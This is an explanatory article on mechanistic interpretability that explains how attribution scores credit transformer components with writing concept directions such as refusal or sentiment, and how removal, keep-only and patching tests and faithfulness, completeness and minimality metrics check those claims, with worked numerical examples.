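# Necessity and sufficiency tests for the components credited with writing a concept direction

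## What does it mean to say that a component writes a concept direction?

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transform them repeatedly before producing the next word. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found concepts that correspond to directions in the activations. For example, the activations shift in roughly one direction when a text is hostile rather than friendly, and in another when the model is about to refuse a request. To find which parts of the model produce such a shift, researchers commonly score every part by how much it contributes along the direction, and credit the parts with the highest scores with producing the concept.

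Crediting a component with writing a concept direction is a causal claim, which researchers can test by intervening on the model. If the highest-scoring components are necessary, the concept's signal should collapse when they are switched off. If they are sufficient, switching off everything else should preserve the signal. Understanding either test requires understanding the score, which is based on the arithmetic that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, uses to build up its activations.

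### A running sum

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, this vector has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer has several attention heads that work in parallel and bring in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer processes each token's vector separately, using a few thousand simple units called neurons. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the token's current vector.

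Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. They also showed that the attention part of a layer's output is a sum of one vector per head. Software usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same output. An MLP sublayer's output is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes its activation (a single number) times its own fixed vector.

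A component is any part of the model that adds a vector to the residual stream, such as an attention head, a whole sublayer or a single neuron. Saying that a component "writes" a vector means only that it adds that vector. The number of components depends on how finely the model is divided. Counting the embedding and whole sublayers gives 2L + 1 components up to layer L. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 208 heads (26 layers of 8), and GPT-2 Small has nearly 37,000 neurons.

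### Where the direction comes from

Suppose someone wants to find the direction for favourable opinion and has a few hundred film reviews, half of them favourable. They run each review through the model and record the residual stream vector at the last token, at one chosen layer. Each review is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries.

One way to get a direction from these points is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations. Training looks for a vector w such that the dot product w · x (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) is high when x comes from a favourable review and low when it doesn't. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) call this number the probe score and distinguish it from the probe's accuracy, which is measured over a whole dataset rather than for one prompt. Component attribution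 explains scores. The paper shows why this is useful with the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message in neutral language. The model may continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed", so an explanation of the next word would miss that the model had registered the toxicity.

The other common recipe needs no training. Average the activations over the favourable reviews, average them over the unfavourable ones, and subtract:

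r = mean of x over favourable reviews − mean of x over unfavourable reviews

This difference of means has both a direction and a length, which is the distance between the two group means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in this way to find a direction for refusal in chat models. They computed one candidate for every layer and every token position after the instruction, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

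The two methods can give different vectors for the same reviews. A probe learns whatever separates the groups, so it may give little weight to a feature that differs on average but also varies a lot within each group. A difference of means includes every average difference between the groups, even unintended ones. If the favourable reviews are also longer, r will partly represent length, and a component that tracks length will score well on "favourable opinion".

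The choice of layer also determines which components are candidates, because only components before that layer can affect the probe's score there. Palit and colleagues based their analysis on the layer where the average probe score rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness, so toxicity has many more candidate components.

### Splitting the projection

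Write x for the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, e for the embedding, and c₁ to cₙ for the outputs of all the earlier components at that token. Then

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products,

w · x = w · e + w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · cₙ

The second line is exact. The projection of the stream onto w, which is the number the probe uses, equals a sum with one term per component. Each term w · c is the attribution score of its component. A probe also adds a constant, which belongs to no component.

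The same algebra works for any fixed direction used to read the residual stream. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applies it to reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. A reward model ends in a dot product with one built-in vector, so no probe has to be trained, and the grade splits into one contribution per sublayer.

A raw projection has an obvious weakness as a measure of who produces the concept. Here is a small model with invented numbers, where w is the direction for favourable opinion:

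| Component | Score on favourable reviews | Score on unfavourable reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Head B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| MLP | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Head A has the highest raw score on favourable reviews, but it adds the same amount on both kinds of review. Head B supplies most of the difference between them. The MLP's contribution is negative in both cases but less so on favourable reviews, so its difference is positive. Because a component can have a high raw score without distinguishing the two kinds of review, "attribution score" usually means the difference between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. These differences add up just as the raw scores do, here to 5.

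Researchers take the difference either pair by pair or between group averages. Nadaf takes it for pairs, a preferred answer against a rejected answer to the same prompt. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, take it between averages. For each component they compute the difference of means of that component's own output, harmful prompts minus harmless ones, which gives a vector r_c. The score is then

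α = (r_c · r) / (r · r)

where r is the refusal direction, itself a difference of means. This version has a convenient property. If r and every r_c come from the same prompts and the same token, the r_c vectors add up to r exactly, so the scores of all the earlier components add up to 1 and each one is a share of the direction.

In the four open models that Siu and colleagues studied, the components they had already selected by intervening on the model accounted for 50 to 63 per cent of r. They attributed the rest to many discarded components with small shares. The largest single shares came from attention sublayers, while the MLPs' shares were smaller and more spread out. Two MLPs in Qwen3-4B had negative shares, meaning that their output pointed less toward refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

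Because some contributions are negative, a claim like "these ten heads account for 80 per cent" depends on what the 80 per cent is a share of. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied next-word predictions in eighteen models, with w set to the direction that raises the score of the predicted word. The contributions pushing against the predicted word came to a median of seven times the net total. A single prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels when measured against the sum of all contributions with their signs ignored, but on dozens when measured against the net. Oskin prefers the net, on the view that the opposing contributions are mostly housekeeping within the stream. That may be right, but a set of components can reach 90 per cent of the net while those outside it write large amounts that happen to cancel, and the score alone does not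 show whether the cancelling matters.

### When a normalisation layer stands in between

The sum is exact for a probe that reads the raw residual stream. But the model normalises the stream before each sublayer and again before the final prediction. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scaling and offset to each entry. The sum is therefore not exact for the model's own output, or for a probe fitted to activations recorded after this step.

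Subtraction, scaling and offset can be folded into w and a constant, but division by σ is a problem because σ depends on the whole vector, and so on every component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats normalisation as a link between all components, in which making one output larger shrinks the effect of all the others.

The usual correction is to run the model, record the value of σ, and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this practice as already widespread. With σ fixed, the normalisation is linear again and the scores add up to the true total, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) explains for the score of a single output word. However, a component's score is a less reliable measure of the change one would see if its output were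 missing, because σ would then have been different.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of the error. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, over 1,000 text sequences, the team compared the fixed-σ score with the change in the correct word's score when the head's output was subtracted from the final stream and the normalisation recomputed. The two differed by about 49 per cent of the average size of the effect. The team then retrained the model until it could run without LayerNorm, and the error fell to zero. The 49 per cent error is large, but the test covers only one small model and the normalisation before the output, so the figure can't be used to estimate the error elsewhere.

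The correction is mostly harmless when ranking components on a single prompt. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that σ changes from step to step during generation but rescales all heads nearly alike at any one step, so their order stays the same. The correction can distort comparisons between inputs, however. Suppose σ is 2 on the favourable reviews in the table and 3 on the unfavourable ones. Head A writes 6 in both cases but now scores 3 and 2, a difference that comes entirely from σ.

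Some architectures also normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The sum over sublayers is still exact if each output is taken after this normalisation, but splitting a sublayer into neurons or heads again requires holding σ fixed.

### The scores in use

Plain projection is called direct feature attribution when the direction stands for a concept, and direct logit attribution when it stands for an output word. In an early case, Arditi and colleagues projected each head's output on harmful instructions onto the refusal direction in a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B. They then examined the eight heads with the highest projections to see how one jailbreak worked.

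A second score is the cosine similarity between a component's output and the concept vector w, which ignores the output's length. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, average this cosine over prompts that contain the concept and keep the heads with the highest values. For the concept "French" in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, five heads stood out, all in layer 16 or later. The method is quick because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt, but the scores don't add up to the total projection onto w. A head that writes a vector of length 0.1 exactly along w has a cosine of 1 but adds only 0.1 to the projection, while a head that writes a vector of length 20 at a cosine of 0.3 adds 6. Because the average covers only prompts that contain the concept, a head like Head A, which writes along the direction on every input, can also rank high.

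The third is the difference of means per component, as Siu and colleagues compute it. The components' contributions still add up to the total, and components that write the same amount on every prompt drop out, but the method needs a good contrasting set. Because it averages, a component that writes strongly along the direction on half the harmful prompts and strongly against it on the other half gets a score near zero.

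All of these scores come from a single unmodified run of the model, or from averages over such runs. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, stresses that although the stream is a sum of contributions, that sum does not guarantee what will happen when one of them changes. If the stream changes at one layer, every later MLP and attention head receives a different input, processes it non-linearly, and writes something different, so the original list of terms no longer applies. Nadaf likewise distinguishes a component's contribution in a reward model from the effect of removing it, and notes that the two can differ. The sum accounts for the probe's reading, but it may not identify the components that the model depends on.

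## What do removing a component and keeping only it each show?

To find out what a model depends on, researchers have to change a component's output and measure the effect. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they changed and measured, and researchers studying concept directions often conflate three different claims.

### Three claims and how to test them

Suppose a head in a chat model has a high score on the refusal direction. Someone could make three claims about this, and each needs its own experiment. The first is that the head produces the direction's value, so the residual stream's projection onto the direction would fall without the head. The second is that the direction drives refusal, so the model would refuse less if the projection were smaller, whichever components had written it. The third is that the head itself drives refusal.

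| Claim | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The component produces the direction's value | The component's output | The projection onto the direction |
| The direction drives the behaviour | The projection, whichever components wrote it | The behaviour |
| The component drives the behaviour | The component's output | The behaviour |

A test's readout is the quantity it measures. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) mostly discuss readouts based on the model's predictions, but they list projection onto a probe as a legitimate alternative.

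There is good evidence that the refusal direction drives refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point to several studies in which removing or adding such a direction changed how a model refused. They found their own directions by difference of means, used probes to check how well the activations separate the prompts, and then ran a separate behavioural test. The probes alone would have shown only that the activations carry the information. In reward models, Nadaf adds larger and larger multiples of a concept vector to the residual stream and records how the grade changes. None of these experiments isolates a component, so they don't show which components matter.

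Even if a direction drives refusal and a head writes part of the projection onto it, removing the head may not stop the model from refusing. Suppose the projection is normally 10 on harmful prompts, the model refuses whenever it exceeds 5, and the head contributes 3. Without the head, the projection falls to 7 and the model still refuses. Removing a head can also affect refusal when the head writes nothing along the direction. The head may supply another signal that later layers use, or its removal may damage the model so badly that it can no longer produce a coherent answer.

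### The removal test and the keep-only test

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or an average over many prompts, and then running the rest of the model. The choice of value can change the result. The removal test ablates the chosen components and measures how far the readout falls, which tests whether they are necessary. The keep-only test ablates every component outside the chosen set and measures how much of the readout remains, which tests whether the chosen components are sufficient.

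Write F(S) for the readout when the components in S work normally and all the others are ablated. For a chosen set C,

removal effect = F(all) − F(all except C)

keep-only effect = F(C) − F(none)

Removing a set of components is the same operation as keeping only its complement, but removing a small set leaves much more of the model intact than keeping only that set. Removing ten heads from Gemma-2-2B leaves 198 heads and every MLP in place, whereas keeping only those ten removes the other 198 and every MLP, so the ten heads receive little of their usual input.

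If each component adds a fixed amount to the readout, whatever the others do, then F(S) is F(none) plus the amounts from the components in S. Both formulas then give the sum of the amounts from C. So the tests can disagree only if components affect one another or if the readout does not rise in proportion to what they add.

Both tests are older than the work on concept directions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the removal of heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed heads in BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little to performance. In the same year, Voita and colleagues had a model learn during training which heads it could do without. This kind of pruning is also a keep-only test, because if a model still works after losing most of its heads, the remaining heads and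 the MLPs are enough.

The same pair of tests appears in research on explaining text classifiers, where the units are words of the input instead of parts of the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for explanations that consist of highlighted passages, drawing on earlier measures by Zaidan and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its original answer on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted passage. Then

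comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good passage has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence in its prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because that score measures how much confidence the classifier loses when it sees only the passage. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues averaged both measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent, and compared the results with a random ranking.

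The two measures sometimes disagreed. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ranking words by the model's attention weights did slightly better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

High values also need careful interpretation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random rankings from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of clinical trial reports, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. Because the rankings were random, the increase could not have come from better explanations.

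### Patching and amplifying

Some experiments that researchers call sufficiency tests leave the rest of the model running. The most common is activation patching. Researchers save the component's output on a prompt that contains the concept, then run a matched prompt without the concept and replace the component's output with the saved one. If the projection rises, or the model starts to refuse, they call the component sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and use it to identify components that are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. In noising, researchers instead copy the concept-absent output into the concept-present run to identify components that are "necessary to maintain" the behaviour. This is a removal test with a particular replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

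Denoising supports a narrower conclusion than the keep-only test. It shows that the change in this component's output is enough to restore the readout while the rest of the model runs on the concept-absent prompt. It misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that register that the answer should be a country.

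A patched component's activation also reflects the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" in response to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. Denoising the head alone does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. The neuron is therefore "sufficient" in the patching sense, although it could not produce the answer without the head.

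In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) conclude that certain attention heads are both necessary and sufficient without reporting a keep-only test. They studied how Llama3-70B, a large open model, continues sequences that follow patterns such as ABA and ABB. They patched the outputs of individual heads between prompts with different patterns or tokens, and called the heads with large effects causally sufficient because changing their outputs altered the answer predictably. They then ablated the top-scoring heads cumulatively. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero, whereas ablating the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only once almost all heads were gone. The removal evidence is strong, and the control strengthens it. But the patching shows only that these heads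 can redirect an otherwise intact model, which leaves open whether they could do the task without the other heads.

Amplifying a component, or multiplying its output by some factor, is an even weaker test. If the readout grows, the component can push it in that direction, but this doesn't show that it normally does. With everything else held fixed, doubling a component's output raises the projection by exactly its raw score, so any component with a positive score passes, and a large enough factor can make even a tiny contribution look important. In the film-review example, Head A writes the same amount on both kinds of review, yet it would pass more easily than Head B.

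Siu and colleagues use "sufficient" in yet another sense. They call a set of components sufficient if erasing the refusal direction from only those components' outputs stops refusals nearly as well as erasing it from every component's output. This shows where an intervention works, but it does not show that the set could produce a refusal by itself.

Any one of these operations can mislead, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence for a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) as a combination of results. Patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

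### Why the tests disagree

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the interactions between components as logic gates. In an AND gate, a later component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. They built a tiny transformer with two heads, A₁ and A₂, whose outputs feed a function that imitates each gate. Its output depends on which heads are working:

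| Gate | Both heads | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With the AND gate, removing A₁ takes the output from 1 to 0, so A₁ is necessary. Keeping only A₁ also gives 0, so it is not sufficient. With the OR gate, the output stays the same whether we remove A₁ or keep only A₁, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. With the ADDER gate, both tests give A₁ an effect of 1 out of 2.5.

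Larger sets can mislead in the same way. A set with only one of two OR writers passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test, because the writer outside the set can still write the direction. A set with only one of two AND writers passes the removal test but fails the keep-only test, because both writers are needed. Running only one test can therefore lead someone to mistake half of a mechanism for all of it.

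Patching has the same limitations. Noising one head at a time finds both heads in an AND gate but neither head in an OR gate, because the other head still has its normal output. Denoising one head at a time gives the opposite result, because the other head's output is still corrupted. Both methods find every head in an ADDER gate. A search that permanently discards each component whose removal seems harmless keeps one head of an OR gate, whichever it tests last, because that head becomes essential once the other is gone. Accordingly, when Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds, the circuits they found by noising alone varied more between runs than those they found by combining noising with denoising.

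Chen and colleagues also looked for gates in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They labelled a connection between components AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the definition, because a connection is labelled OR only if it seemed unimportant when removed. The labels also depend on noising and denoising selecting about the same number of connections, because otherwise ADDER connections get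 the wrong label.

Chen and colleagues report a less circular finding, which relies on the functions an earlier analysis had assigned to GPT-2 Small's heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues are cautious about the practical gain, since the combined method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than those from noising alone.

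The gate also depends on the readout. Suppose two heads each write 4 along the refusal direction and nothing else writes along it. If the readout is the projection itself, they form an ADDER gate. If the readout is whether the model refuses, they form an OR gate when refusal requires a projection above 3, and an AND gate when it requires one above 6. Their attribution scores are the same in all three cases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about all-or-nothing readouts because a real contributor can seem irrelevant when it isn't enough to cross the threshold, and one contributor among many can seem decisive when it happens to be the one that crosses it. Kadem and Zheng note that once the effect of removing a component depends on which others are present, its importance is no longer a property of that component alone.

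### A test that cannot fail

The projection onto a concept direction is a sum, which makes it an ADDER gate as long as each component's output stays fixed. This creates a trap for anyone who tries to check attribution scores by ablation. Write P for the projection at the probe's layer. Replace the output cₖ of one component with some other vector cₖ′, hold every other term fixed, and call the new projection P′. All the other terms cancel, and the change is

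P − P′ = w · cₖ − w · cₖ′

If the replacement is zero, the change equals the component's raw attribution score. If the replacement is the component's average output on concept-absent prompts, the change averaged over concept-present prompts equals the difference score. For a set of components, the change is the sum of their scores, so the keep-only test adds no information either. The score and the ablation effect agree perfectly for any direction w, even a random one in an untrained model, so their agreement provides no evidence about the concept.

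An experiment can be circular in this way without looking circular. One example is subtracting a head's output from a recorded residual stream and applying the probe again. Another is path patching with the probe as the target. Path patching lets a change reach only a chosen target, whereas ordinary patching lets it affect every later component, so patching directly to the probe recomputes the score. Even a full re-run cannot test a component in the last sublayer before the probe, because no later component can respond.

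Re-running the later components makes the test informative for earlier ones. In the film-review example, the favourable reviews had a total of 10, of which Head B supplied 4 and the MLP −1. If researchers remove Head B and hold the MLP's output fixed, the total falls to 6, as Head B's score predicts. If they instead re-run the MLP and it writes +2 without Head B's output, the total is 9, so removing Head B lowers it by 1 instead of 4. Head B's score correctly measured its contribution to the original run but did not accurately predict the effect of removing it.

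Testing components together can reveal dependences that testing them one at a time misses, provided the later components are rerun in each test. For example, two early heads may pass the same information to a later MLP that writes along the direction. Removing either head alone barely changes the projection onto the direction, so the dependence appears only when both are removed.

Behavioural measurements also depend on the layers after the probe, which may or may not use what the component wrote. These layers have to run normally after the intervention. If researchers hold everything fixed up to the output and measure the change in one word's score, they are doing direct logit attribution, apart from any effect of the final normalisation.

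Nadaf found that attribution scores can rank components very differently from a test that runs the model again. He patched two reward models by swapping sublayer outputs between preferred and rejected answers, re-ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the grade. Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the average rank correlation between attribution scores and patching effects was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nadaf suggests that a single-number output may leave more room for redundant pathways to compensate. Both models are the same size and from the Llama 3 family, so the figures may not carry over to concept directions in chat models.

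## How are faithfulness, completeness and minimality measured?

The removal test and the keep-only test each produce a change in the readout. A change of 3 is large if the readout is normally 4 and small if it is normally 400, so researchers convert the changes into scores with known ideal values. Most of these scores derive from a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences.

### The original criteria

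*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses on the Mary-and-John sentences, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. The paper measured the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the intact model, this was 3.56.

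To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name came twice. They left the MLPs running, so their keep-only test ablated only the heads outside the 26. Those 26 heads could not have done the task by themselves, since the logit difference fell to −1.1 when the team ablated every MLP after the first.

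With F(S) again standing for the readout when only the components in S work normally, the first criterion for a circuit C is

faithfulness: |F(all) − F(C)| should be small

The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it reached 87 per cent of the model's performance.

This isn't enough when a model contains an OR gate. In Wang and colleagues' thought experiment, the gate joins two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, so C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. When the team ablated the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Their second criterion therefore compares the circuit with the model after the same damage to both:

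completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C without K) − F(all without K)| should be small

In the thought experiment, removing K = C₁ leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the full model still does the task through C₂. The difference is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and the differences were small. They then searched for larger differences by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head from a small random sample that gave the largest difference. This search found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's strictest test. The subsets with large differences mixed heads of several kinds, so it was hard to tell from them what the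 circuit was missing.

The third criterion guards against padding:

minimality: for every component v in C, some subset K of C (not containing v) should make |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| large

The choice of K matters because a component can seem unnecessary until its duplicates are removed. For example, with two similar heads already ablated, removing one of the heads that detect repeated names lowered the readout from 1.05 to 0.60. But the researcher picks the K that makes v look important, so the test is easy to pass. One backup head passed even though removing it only lowered the readout from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a rise also counts as evidence that a component is needed. Removing one of the three name-copying heads raised the readout from 1.91 to 2.11.

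Of the three measures, faithfulness was the worst at telling circuits apart. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that omitted the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. The cruder circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's. Ablating random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but the full circuit passed both tests. Only the greedy search found similar faults in both circuits.

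### Normalised ratios

Differences in logits are hard to compare across tasks, models and readouts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, divide by the distance between the full model and a model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(none)) / (F(all) − F(none))

completeness = (F(all except C) − F(none)) / (F(all) − F(none))

Faithfulness is 1 when the set reproduces the full readout and 0 when it does no better than an empty set. Completeness is the faithfulness of the set's complement, so a low score is good. It also equals 1 minus the ratio of the removal effect to the denominator used for faithfulness. *RelP* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both give the ideals as 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open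 model from Meta, came close to both ideals on the task of choosing a singular or plural verb.

The ratios test very little of the original completeness criterion. When K is empty, Wang and colleagues' difference is |F(C) − F(all)|, the shortfall in faithfulness. When K is the whole of C, it is |F(none) − F(all except C)|, the numerator of the completeness ratio. The ratios cover only these two cases, not the subsets in between.

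Faithfulness and completeness scores don't measure minimality. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) cites the observation that the entire network is trivially optimal for both. Each score should therefore be reported with the size of the component set.

### The projection as the readout

For a concept direction w, the readout can be the projection at the probe's layer and token. Let x_S be the residual stream there when the model runs on a concept-present prompt with only the components in S intact, and let F(S) be the average of w · x_S over such prompts. Then

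faithfulness = (mean w · x_C − mean w · x_none) / (mean w · x_all − mean w · x_none)

completeness = (mean w · x_rest − mean w · x_none) / (mean w · x_all − mean w · x_none)

where "rest" is every component outside C. The probe's constant and the embedding's contribution appear in every term, so they cancel.

Subtracting the baseline matters more for projections than for logits. A logit difference of 0 means that the model prefers neither name, and Miller and colleagues describe a common score that omits the baseline and reports F(C) / F(all) as a percentage. A projection of 0 has no such natural meaning. In the film-review example, the projection was 10 on favourable reviews and 5 on unfavourable ones. If researchers ablate every component to its average on unfavourable reviews, the projection is still 5, so an empty set of components would score 50% without the baseline. With the baseline,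 keeping only Head B and holding the other outputs at their averages gives (9 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.8. Head A, which writes 6 on every review, gets 0.

The choice of prompts can also make the denominator zero. If researchers average the projection over equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews and ablate to the averages over that same mixture, F(all) and F(none) are both 7.5 and the ratio is undefined. Name-completion and verb tasks avoid this because their readouts compare a right answer with a wrong one on every prompt. For a concept direction, researchers can average only over prompts where the concept is present, or use the gap between the two kinds of prompt as the readout.

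When components don't interact, the keep-only and removal effects are equal, so

faithfulness + completeness = 1

Faithfulness is then the set's share of the total attribution score. If the faithfulness scores of the set and the rest of the model add up to more than 1, this indicates redundancy between them. For example, both scores are 1 when the set is one of the two heads in an OR gate. A sum below 1 means that the set and the rest depend on each other, as in an AND gate, where both scores are 0. A sum of 1 doesn't rule out either, because redundancy and dependence can cancel out.

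Faithfulness scores also depend on which components stay on in every run. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because components in the earliest layers mostly handle particular words, and their test prompts used different words from the prompts used to find the circuit. This is sensible, but the resulting score doesn't cover the early layers.

### Five components, worked through

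Suppose only five components, A to E, write along a concept direction. The readout is the projection onto that direction, and ablated components write nothing. F(all) is 10 and F(none) is 0. B and C depend on an input from D, and E is a backup for A.

| Component | Attribution score | When it writes | Readout without it | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | always | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | only if D is intact | 7 | 3 |
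| C | 2 | only if D is intact | 8 | 2 |
| D | 1 | always | 4 | 6 |
| E | 0 | writes 3, only if A is ablated | 10 | 0 |

The scores add up to 10, as they must, but they are poor predictors of how much the total drops when a component is removed. Removing A takes away 4, but E replaces 3 of it. Removing D takes away its own 1 and also stops B and C from contributing. The rank correlation between the scores and the drops is 0.1.

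We can then rank the components by score and test the top one, the top two and so on. The second column shows the faithfulness we would predict from the scores if the components did not interact.

| Set | Predicted faithfulness | Actual faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

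Adding B and C does not change faithfulness, because D is still missing. A, B and C together have 90 per cent of the attribution score but recover only 40 per cent of the readout. Adding D, which has a score of only 1, raises faithfulness from 0.4 to 1. The set A to D is then sufficient but incomplete. Ablating it leaves 0.3 of the readout, because E is still there and starts to write.

The pair A and B shows why the sum of the two scores can mislead. Its faithfulness of 0.4 and completeness of 0.6 add up to 1, as they would if the components did not interact. Without interactions, however, the scores would be 0.7 and 0.3. The sum is still 1 because the missing D removes 3 in the faithfulness test and the backup E adds 3 in the completeness test.

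The subset version of completeness locates the fault in the circuit A to D more precisely. With K = {A} removed, the circuit has B, C and D left and reads 6, while the full model also has E and reads 9. The difference is 3 for every K that contains A and 0 for every K that doesn't, so the circuit is missing whatever replaces A.

The ratio misses this fault if E also needs D in order to write. Ablating A through D then stops E from writing too, so completeness is 0 and the set looks perfect on both ratios. But with K = {A}, the circuit still reads 6 and the model 9.

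E has a score of 0, and removing it alone doesn't change the readout, so a search that ablated components one at a time would have discarded it. It still belongs in the explanation because it passes the minimality test. When K = {A} is removed from the full set of five, the readout is 9 with E and 6 without it.

### The faithfulness curve and its areas

The faithfulness curve plots actual faithfulness against the number of components kept. In the example, it climbs to 0.4, stays flat for two steps, and then jumps to 1. With the curve, researchers don't have to justify a single cut-off, but two methods are easier to compare when each is summarized by one number.

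Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding circuits, define two such numbers. Let k be the share of the model's connections that the circuit includes, and f(k) the normalised faithfulness at that size. Then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk from 0 to 1

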